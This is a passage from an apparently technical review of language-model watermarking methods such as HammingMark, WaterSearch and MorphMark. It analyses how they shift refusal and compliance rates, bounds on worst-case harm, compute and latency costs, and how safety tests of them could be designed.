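Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*, try to reject fewer sentences in the first place. Their method, HammingMark, reduces each sentence to eight bits, one for each random plane, depending on which side of the plane the sentence falls. The software accepts a candidate if at least six of its bits match those of the previous sentence. (The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of bits in which they differ, so the accepted codes form a neighbourhood around the previous one.)

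Of the 256 possible codes, 37 (14%) pass, but a larger share of continuations pass because consecutive sentences usually have related meanings. When Sun and colleagues drew 300 continuations from the unwatermarked model for each of 100 prompts, 58% passed on average. With 37 randomly chosen codes instead, 15% passed. SemStamp's rule accepted only 4%, although a quarter of its regions are valid.

Each returned sentence took 2.2 draws on average. Sun and colleagues calculate that this is 73% fewer than the most efficient earlier method needed. The comparison is probably not like for like, because their figures for the older methods are identical to those Huo and colleagues had published for tokens generated per returned token, in tests with a different model and dataset.

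HammingMark detected 97 to 100% of unedited texts at a false positive rate of 1%, and perplexity stayed within 0.3 of the unwatermarked model's. Loosening the older rules did not work as well. With half of its regions valid, SemStamp needed 2.9 candidates per sentence, but the detector detected only 6% of texts.

The method distorts the model's output even when averaged over keys, because every key favours sentences that resemble the one before. A sentence passes for 67% of keys if its cosine similarity to the previous sentence is 0.7, but for 31% if the similarity is 0.3. A model that uses this watermark will therefore probably change the subject less often, and warnings or corrections that interrupt an explanation may become rarer, though no one appears to have tested this.

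The watermark need not harm the opening of an answer, because the detector compares only consecutive sentences within the text. A provider could leave the first sentence unconstrained without losing any evidence. The choice between refusing and complying, which is usually made in that sentence, would then follow the original probabilities.

### Accepting most answers as they are

Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, give up on identifying individual texts. Their aim is to estimate what share of a large collection came from a watermarked model while revealing little about any one author. The rejection sampler is simple:

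1. The model writes a complete answer, and a keyed hash of the whole token sequence colours it green or red with equal probability.
2. If the answer is green, the software returns it.
3. If it is red, the software returns it with probability exp(−ε_p) and otherwise draws again. After 20 draws, it returns the last one regardless.

The privacy parameter ε_p, which is unrelated to the watermark gap ε, limits how much the key can change the probability of any answer. Each answer's acceptance probability is either 1 or exp(−ε_p), so the average acceptance probability, a, lies between those values. By Bayes' rule, accepting an answer multiplies its original probability by its acceptance probability divided by a. This factor is between exp(−ε_p) and exp(ε_p). The cap of 20 draws only moves the result closer to the original distribution.

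At ε_p = 1, the software accepts 37% of red answers. If half of the model's probability is on green answers, the acceptance rate a is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.68, so each returned answer takes an average of 1/0.68 ≈ 1.5 draws. Han and Hashimoto measured about the same number of draws on web text, essays and code.

This watermark would have little effect in the invented case. If the model has many ways to refuse and many ways to comply, about half of each are green and compliance stays near 5%. In the worst case, the key makes every refusal red and every compliant answer green, which raises compliance to 12.5%.

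The resulting signal is very faint. About 73% of watermarked answers are green, compared with 50% of other texts, so a single green answer is very weak evidence of a watermark. In a large collection, the share of green texts can be used to estimate how many are watermarked. If 30% are watermarked, about 57% should be green. In repeated tests on mixtures of 2,000 texts at ε_p = 1, the average estimate was off by only 0.4 percentage points, but individual estimates varied more, with 90% falling in a band about 14 points wide. Changing one token in the hashed part of a text gives the text a new random colour, so even light editing erases the mark.

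### Several seeds and an unwatermarked reference

Lin, Shao and colleagues take a different route: they keep the ordinary watermark but choose among texts generated under different seeds. In their method, described in Lin, Shao and colleagues (2025), *WaterSearch*, the model writes five versions of each chunk. One has no watermark and serves as a reference. The other four use a green list under four different seeds from a pool whose order depends on the key. The software returns the version that maximises

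α · similarity to the reference + (1 − α) · share of green tokens

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the share of acceptable sentences above. It then repeats the process for the next chunk.

The detector has no record of which seed was used, so for each chunk it tries all four, takes the highest count of green tokens and corrects for having picked the highest of four. It then combines the results for all the chunks into one test.

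Lin and colleagues compared WaterSearch with ordinary watermarks on ten tasks, including questions, summaries and code. They set the watermark strength so that detectors caught about 95% of texts. The figures below are for Qwen2.5-7B. KoLA tests factual knowledge, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts.

| Watermark | Overall score | KoLA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
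| Soft green list | 17.6 | 3.1 | 36.1 |
| Soft, with WaterSearch | 21.5 | 9.9 | 45.9 |
| Hard green list | 14.2 | 6.2 | 13.6 |
| Hard, with WaterSearch | 23.5 | 13.3 | 29.3 |

The hard version, which forbids red tokens, gained more because it had more damage to repair. These comparisons include no unwatermarked model, so it is unclear how much of the loss WaterSearch recovered.

Selection probably matters more than the pool of seeds. In a separate comparison, WaterSearch scored 16.4, while choosing among finished answers that carried an ordinary soft green-list watermark scored 15.7. The model appears to have been Llama-2-7B. A single soft-watermarked answer from that model had scored 11.8, so if it was the model used, selection alone accounted for about 85% of the gain.

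Different seeds should still help when one colouring decides a whole answer, because four seeds give four chances of a favourable colouring. In the invented case, each watermarked candidate complies 8.5% of the time on average. Suppose the software always picks a candidate of the same kind as the reference if there is one. It then returns a compliant answer only if the reference and at least one of the four candidates comply, or if all four candidates comply, which almost never happens. Compliance is then 1.5%, below the original 5%.

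This is a kind of majority vote, so it strengthens whatever the model usually does. If the original model complied with a harmful request 95% of the time, WaterSearch would reduce refusals from 5% to 1.5%, whereas a reward model would increase them. The reference also contains the original model's mistakes, so when it states a falsehood confidently, similarity favours the candidates that repeat it.

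In the formula, a higher weight α favours similarity to the reference, but Lin and colleagues report that a higher α made the watermark easier to detect and the text worse. Anyone who uses the method should therefore check α for themselves.

### How much can one key raise the probability of a harmful text?

Averages over keys can hide bad keys, so let R be the largest factor by which any single key can multiply a text's original probability. Because the probability of a group of texts is the sum of their individual probabilities, a key can also multiply the probability of any group, such as all the harmful answers to a request, by at most R.

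The green-list watermark multiplies a green token's probability by exp(δ)/Z. With δ = 2 and a quarter of the probability on green tokens, this factor is 7.39/2.60, or 2.85. If all T tokens of a text are green, the text's probability rises by a factor of 2.85ᵀ.

Choosing one of M whole texts gives R = M, by the same union bound as for best-of-N. WaterMax makes a new choice for every chunk, so ten drafts per chunk give a factor of ten per chunk. The sentence-level methods have a factor of 1/α per sentence, where α is again the share of acceptable sentences. PMark keeps 4 candidates out of 64, so its factor is 16. In WaterSearch, the choice among seeds multiplies the factors from the green list by another four.

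The table applies these limits to a 200-token answer with ten sentences or chunks of 20 tokens each:

| Scheme | Limit for one choice | Limit for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| WaterSearch, four seeds | 5 × 10⁹ per chunk | 10⁹⁷ |
| Green list | 2.85 per token | 10⁹¹ |
| PMark, four halvings | 16 per sentence | 10¹² |
| WaterMax, ten drafts | 10 per chunk | 10¹⁰ |
| SemStamp, α = 0.25 | 4 per sentence | 10⁶ |
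| HammingMark, α = 0.58 | 1.7 per sentence | 230 |
| One of M whole texts | M | M |
| Rejection sampler, ε_p = 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The rows for SemStamp and HammingMark assume the same α for every sentence. In practice α varies with the context, and if only 4% of the candidates for a sentence are acceptable, its factor is 25.

A low limit has a cost, because the texts that a detector flags are also a group of texts. The watermark can make them at most R times as likely, so

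detection rate ≤ R × false positive rate

where the false positive rate is the one for the model's own unwatermarked answers. To catch 96% of texts at a false positive rate of one in a million, R has to be at least 960,000. Han and Hashimoto's sampler, with R = 2.7, can't catch more than 2.7% of texts at a false positive rate of 1%, which is exactly the privacy it promises. HammingMark falls in between. With ten sentences and R = 230, it could catch at most 0.2% of texts at 1 in 100,000, so strict detection needs longer texts.

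Therefore, no watermark can reliably identify single texts and also keep R small. But a designer can influence whether the large ratios occur in harmless choices of wording or in the few sentences where a model abandons a refusal.

These limits describe only the worst case. The green list has a limit of 10⁹¹, yet it added only about 46 unsafe answers to the 3,819 that Qwen2-7B gave in Verma and colleagues' tests. Few harmful texts consist entirely of green tokens, and the direction of an answer often depends on one or two early choices, so only one or two factors apply. A limit is most useful for rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer one time in a million and the answer depends on its first sentence, PMark can raise that rate to at most 16 in a million under any key.

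### What the experiments leave out

None of the papers on WaterMax, PMark, HammingMark, Han and Hashimoto's sampler or WaterSearch reports a safety test. The closest they come to measuring truthfulness is the KoLA and HotpotQA scores above and a test in which a model using HammingMark answered questions from an online forum. Its answers scored 0.33 for overlap with the reference answers, compared with 0.34 for unwatermarked ones, but an answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the main fact wrong.

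Verma and colleagues' prompts would suit all these methods. For WaterMax, the most informative test would compare two drafts per chunk with ten, with and without beam search. If repeated refusals cause harm, compliance should rise with the number of drafts and rise further with beam search. For PMark, the average over keys should not change, so researchers would need to compare individual keys. At least 50 keys would be sensible, because only one in 16 may be harmful, and a sample of ten would then include no harmful key about half the time.

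## What does resampling cost, and what else could be done?

Choosing between two candidates doubles the number of tokens a provider generates. If the reward model is as large as the generator, the procedure takes roughly four times the computation of one plain answer. The wait for a complete answer grows much less, but users can no longer read the answer as it is generated. Gentler watermarks that need only one answer avoid most of these drawbacks, though their safety is largely unmeasured.

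### Arithmetic

A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore performs 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion for a 500-token answer. Generating two answers takes 16 trillion operations, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes another 16 trillion. The total is four times the computation needed to generate one answer.

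A reward model has to read every token of an answer to score it, so its arithmetic grows with the answer's length. In this example, scoring accounts for half of the arithmetic whether the answer has 50 tokens or 5,000. Verma and colleagues instead describe scoring as a fixed amount of computation that shrinks as a share of the total when answers get longer, because a reward model returns a single number whatever the length.

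The scorer's share of the computation depends mainly on its size. An 8-billion-parameter scorer adds about 11% to the arithmetic of generating with a 70-billion-parameter model, so best-of-2 would take about 2.2 times the arithmetic of generating a single answer.

A long prompt also lowers the multiple, because each model can read the prompt once and reuse the stored results for every candidate. The table shows the arithmetic for two 8-billion-parameter models and 500-token answers, relative to one plain answer:

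| Length of prompt | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 tokens | 2.1 | 2.3 |

If the scorer reads the prompt afresh for each candidate, the figures in the last row rise to 3.0 and 5.1.

Verma and colleagues add that the price of running models keeps falling. That makes resampling and single answers equally cheaper, so resampling still costs the same multiple of a single answer. They argue more convincingly that many providers already run safety filters on every answer, and that scoring can run alongside them.

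### Delay, streaming and memory

Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time and the chip must fetch all the parameters from memory for each one. At two bytes each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, reads about 2 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 8 milliseconds and a 500-token answer at least 4 seconds. A reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. At half the chip's top arithmetic speed, it would process two such answers in about a tenth of a second. So scoring adds little delay, even though it takes as much arithmetic as writing.

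Each fetch can also serve several candidates, so a chip with spare capacity generates two answers in little more time than one. Verma and colleagues therefore expect only a modest delay, but their overhead analysis contains no timings. A busy provider already fills its chips with other users' requests, so each extra candidate displaces one of those requests. With two candidates per answer, the provider needs nearly twice as many chips for generation alone.

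The user also has to wait for the longest candidate. If half of a model's answers have 200 tokens and half have 600, the average length is 400 tokens, but the longer of two answers averages 500 and the longest of four averages 575. The wait therefore grows by 25% with two candidates and 44% with four, even if the chip writes them all at full speed.

Most chat products stream their answers, showing each word as the model writes it. Best-of-N can't do this, because the software has to finish all the answers before it can pick one. The user waits 4 seconds or more for the first word of a 500-token answer, instead of a fraction of a second, and over half a minute for a 4,000-token answer.

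Methods that choose chunk by chunk can release each chunk as soon as they have chosen it. For this reason, Giboulot and Furon recommend keeping only one candidate after each round of WaterMax. A provider could also use a reward model chunk by chunk, but the reward model would then have to score unfinished answers.

Memory is a smaller problem. While writing, a model stores intermediate results for every token so far, which take up about 0.13 megabytes per token in LLaMA-3.1-8B. With a 1,000-token prompt, one 500-token answer needs about 200 megabytes. Four such answers need about 390 megabytes if they share the prompt's stored results and 790 if they don't. The reward model's parameters take up 16 gigabytes, but all users can share one copy.

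WaterSearch, the method of Lin and colleagues, saves memory by discarding the losing versions after each chunk, so it never stores several complete answers. They found that the extra versions hardly slowed generation when the prompt was short. The slowdown was noticeable with long prompts, but it grew more slowly than the number of versions.

### Measured costs

Researchers have measured the cost of several methods that embed a watermark by selection:

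| Method | Unit it chooses | Candidates per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Han and Hashimoto's sampler, ε_p = 1 | Whole text | Fewer than 1.5 |
| Han and Hashimoto's sampler, ε_p = 3 | Whole text | About 2 |
| k-SemStamp | Sentence | 4.9 |
| SemStamp | Sentence | 8.8 |
| WaterMax | Chunk | 10 |
| PMark | Sentence | 64 |

The figures for whole texts come from Han and Hashimoto, who used texts of only 50 to 100 tokens. Their sampler takes little compute because its watermark is so weak. Diaa and colleagues compared the sentence-level methods on 1,024 news prompts with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

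The number of candidates does not reliably predict the delay. SemStamp draws its candidates one after another and stops when one passes, whereas PMark can draw all 64 at once. PMark might therefore finish a sentence sooner on an idle chip, although it generates about seven times as many tokens.

WaterMax is the only method in the table with a published running time. Giboulot and Furon used it to generate 296 texts on one A100 in about 30 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the green-list or Gumbel watermark. WaterMax took five times as long to generate ten times the tokens. Extra drafts of a chunk add less time than extra chunks, because drafts can be generated in parallel but each chunk can only be started after the one before it is finished.

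The first few candidates also bring most of the benefit. In Lin and colleagues' tests with Llama-2-7B, the overall task score was 11.8 with an ordinary green-list watermark. WaterSearch raised it to 15.2 with two watermarked versions of each chunk and to 16.5 with six, so two versions gave about 70% of the gain from six. The method also has to generate an unwatermarked reference for each chunk.

### Drawing fewer candidates

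A provider that needs only an acceptable answer can stop at the first candidate that passes a check. If the share of candidates that pass is a, this takes 1/a draws on average. In the invented case with the unlucky colouring, the watermarked model complies with a harmful request 28% of the time. With a perfect safety check and a limit of four draws, the software returns a compliant answer 0.6% of the time, as often as best-of-4, but needs 1.4 draws on average instead of four.

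Drawing one answer at a time saves computation but adds delay, because each new draw starts only after the last one has failed. In this example, 28% of users wait for a second answer and 2% for a fourth. The provider also cannot pick the most truthful or helpful of several safe answers.

The average pass rate can make early stopping seem to need fewer draws than it does. Suppose that 95% of candidates pass on nine-tenths of the prompts but only 10% pass on the rest. The average pass rate is 86.5%, which suggests 1.2 draws per prompt. The true average is 1.9, because the difficult prompts take ten draws each on average. A similar effect may partly explain why SemStamp needs 8.8 draws, rather than the four expected if a quarter of its regions are valid. The software also rejects sentences close to a region's border.

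A provider could also save compute by dropping weak candidates before they are finished. It could generate the first 50 tokens of four answers, score them and continue only the best. For a 500-token answer, that means generating 650 tokens instead of 2,000. This should work fairly well for refusals, which usually show in the opening words, but it can't catch a factual error that comes later.

A provider could also resample answers only to risky prompts. If a classifier flags 2% of all requests and the provider draws four candidates for each, it generates only 6% more answers overall. If the classifier recognises 90% of harmful requests, the model in the unlucky case above would comply with about 3.4% of all harmful requests, still below the original 5%. Selective resampling would also help with harmless prompts that look harmful, since the classifier would probably flag many of them. It would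 do little for truthfulness, because questions that invite misconceptions don't look risky.

Verma and colleagues suggest adjusting N to the damage observed, but leave this to future work.

### Long reasoning and agents

The tests above used fairly short answers, but many current models reason at length before they reply. Verma and colleagues argue that scoring adds comparatively little compute for such models. That is true, but generation adds a lot if every candidate repeats the reasoning. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, best-of-4 then generates 42,000 tokens instead of 10,500.

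If users don't see the reasoning, it doesn't need a watermark. In their coding tests, Han and Hashimoto watermarked only the answer. A provider could therefore let the model reason once, without a watermark, and resample only the answer. Best-of-4 would then generate 12,000 tokens, 14% more than a single answer with its reasoning. If the model decides during its reasoning whether to refuse, the watermark would also have less influence on that decision.

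Resampling is harder for agents because some of their actions can't be undone. The software has to choose before each action, for example by drafting four emails and sending only the best, and the delays add up over the task. Scoring can also take far more computation than writing. If an agent has a history of 20,000 tokens and considers two possible steps of 200 tokens each, a scorer that rereads the history for both reads 40,400 tokens to judge 400 new ones. The scorer can avoid almost all of this rereading by storing the history, as the generator does.

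### Weaker watermarks and lower temperatures

The simplest alternative to resampling is a smaller bonus δ. In the invented case, δ = 2 raises compliance from 5% to 8.5% on average over colourings, while δ = 1 raises it to only 5.8%. Halving the bonus removes more than three-quarters of the average harm. But if a quarter of the model's probability falls on green tokens at each step, the detector then needs about four times as much text to reach the same z-score. For small bonuses, the average harm and the evidence per token are both roughly proportional to δ². A smaller bonus therefore suits long texts much better than short answers.

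Lowering the temperature also narrows the watermark gap, as Verma and colleagues found, but it makes the model's answers less varied and can weaken detection. Giboulot and Furon found that the Gumbel watermark was highly detectable only at high temperatures, which providers rarely use.

Adding safety instructions to the prompt would take almost no extra computation. Verma and colleagues reject this approach because it requires careful wording and works poorly on unfamiliar requests, but they base this on earlier work and did not compare the approach with resampling.

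### Adapting the watermark to each token

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *MorphMark*, vary the strength of the green-list watermark from token to token. If w is the share of the model's probability on green tokens, their method raises it to

w + r(1 − w)

where the strength r increases with w. The watermark is therefore strong when the model already favours green tokens and weak when it would have to push the model towards unlikely ones.

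This suits the choice between refusing and complying. In the simplest version, r equals w. If only "comply" is green, its probability rises from 5% to 9.75%, compared with 28% under the ordinary green list. If only "refuse" is green, the probability of "comply" falls to 0.25%. Its average over colourings stays at exactly 5%. The published method also applies almost no watermark when w is below a threshold. If that threshold is above 5%, no colouring can make this model comply more often. However, the method then tends to reinforce the model's usual choice, so a model that usually answers a harmful request would answer it even more often.

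In tests on news text with OPT-6.7B, MorphMark took 3 to 5% longer to generate text than the ordinary green list. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.5% of the texts watermarked with either method. Perplexity was 9.0 without a watermark, 10.0 with the green list and 9.7 to 9.9 with MorphMark, so MorphMark avoided between a tenth and a third of the increase. OPT is a base model without safety training, so these tests can't show whether MorphMark preserves refusals.

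Another approach is to watermark only some tokens. *Learning to Watermark* (Wang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small neural network to decide whether to mark each token, based on the meaning of the preceding text, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution and the share of tokens marked so far. The network is trained to favor marking high-entropy tokens, where a change is less likely to damage the text. The paper reports lower perplexity than earlier watermarks without a loss of detectability.

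If a model has a 95% chance of refusing and a 5% chance of complying, the entropy is low, so the network would probably not mark the token. At 50% each, the entropy is more than three times as high, and the network is more likely to mark the token. Requests would therefore get the least protection when the model is least certain whether to refuse them.

Selective marking can also make detection take more computation, because the detector has to work out which tokens carry the mark. If the tokens were chosen by their entropy, the detector has to run a language model over the text to measure it. In the MorphMark tests, detection with an older selective method called SWEET required loading the full 6.7-billion-parameter model and took 62 milliseconds per text, compared with 32 for the ordinary green list. Leaving the first few tokens of every answer unmarked, as suggested earlier, doesn't require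 a model for detection. If the detector counts all 200 tokens of a text and five are unmarked, the z-score falls by only about 2.5%.

HeavyWater and SimplexWater, by Tsur and colleagues, are designed to extract more evidence from nearly certain tokens without changing the model's probabilities when averaged over keys. This could allow reliable detection without the flattening that the green list and the modified Gumbel watermark cause, although a single unlucky key could still do harm.

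Of these alternatives, only the smaller bonus and the lower temperature have published results on alignment. Those results are Verma and colleagues' reward scores, not counts of unsafe or false answers. The main tests of the others measured detection, fluency and performance on ordinary tasks.

Developers may also be able to do the selection once, during training, instead of for every answer. Giboulot and Furon suggest training a model on WaterMax's output so that it learns to write watermarked text directly. Verma and colleagues propose building their selection step into preference training. Either approach would remove the extra computation per answer, but the trained model would need its own safety tests.

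### A fair comparison

Researchers would have to compare resampling and a gentler watermark at the same detection rate to choose between them. Lin and colleagues did this for ordinary tasks, but some required answers of only a few words, so the standard soft green list needed a bonus of 10 or 12. A safety test should use answers of realistic length, a strict false positive rate such as 1 in 100,000, and detection rates measured after selection.

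The comparison should also give every method the same amount of compute, including compute for scoring. Best-of-2 with a reward model as large as the generator uses enough compute to generate one answer with a model four times the generator's size. It can therefore be fairly compared with a gentle watermark on that larger model, or with best-of-4 using a very small scorer. The compute used for detection should be reported separately, since a provider may check far fewer texts than it generates.

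Models using each method would answer Verma and colleagues' harmful, harmless and truthfulness prompts under at least 50 keys, and a judge unrelated to the reward model would count unsafe answers, overrefusals and false answers. The baselines would be unwatermarked models with one, two and four candidates. If a single answer with a gentle watermark matched a single unwatermarked one under nearly every key, the provider would not need resampling as a repair. If it matched only on average across keys, the provider could reserve resampling for the prompts that go wrong under its own key.
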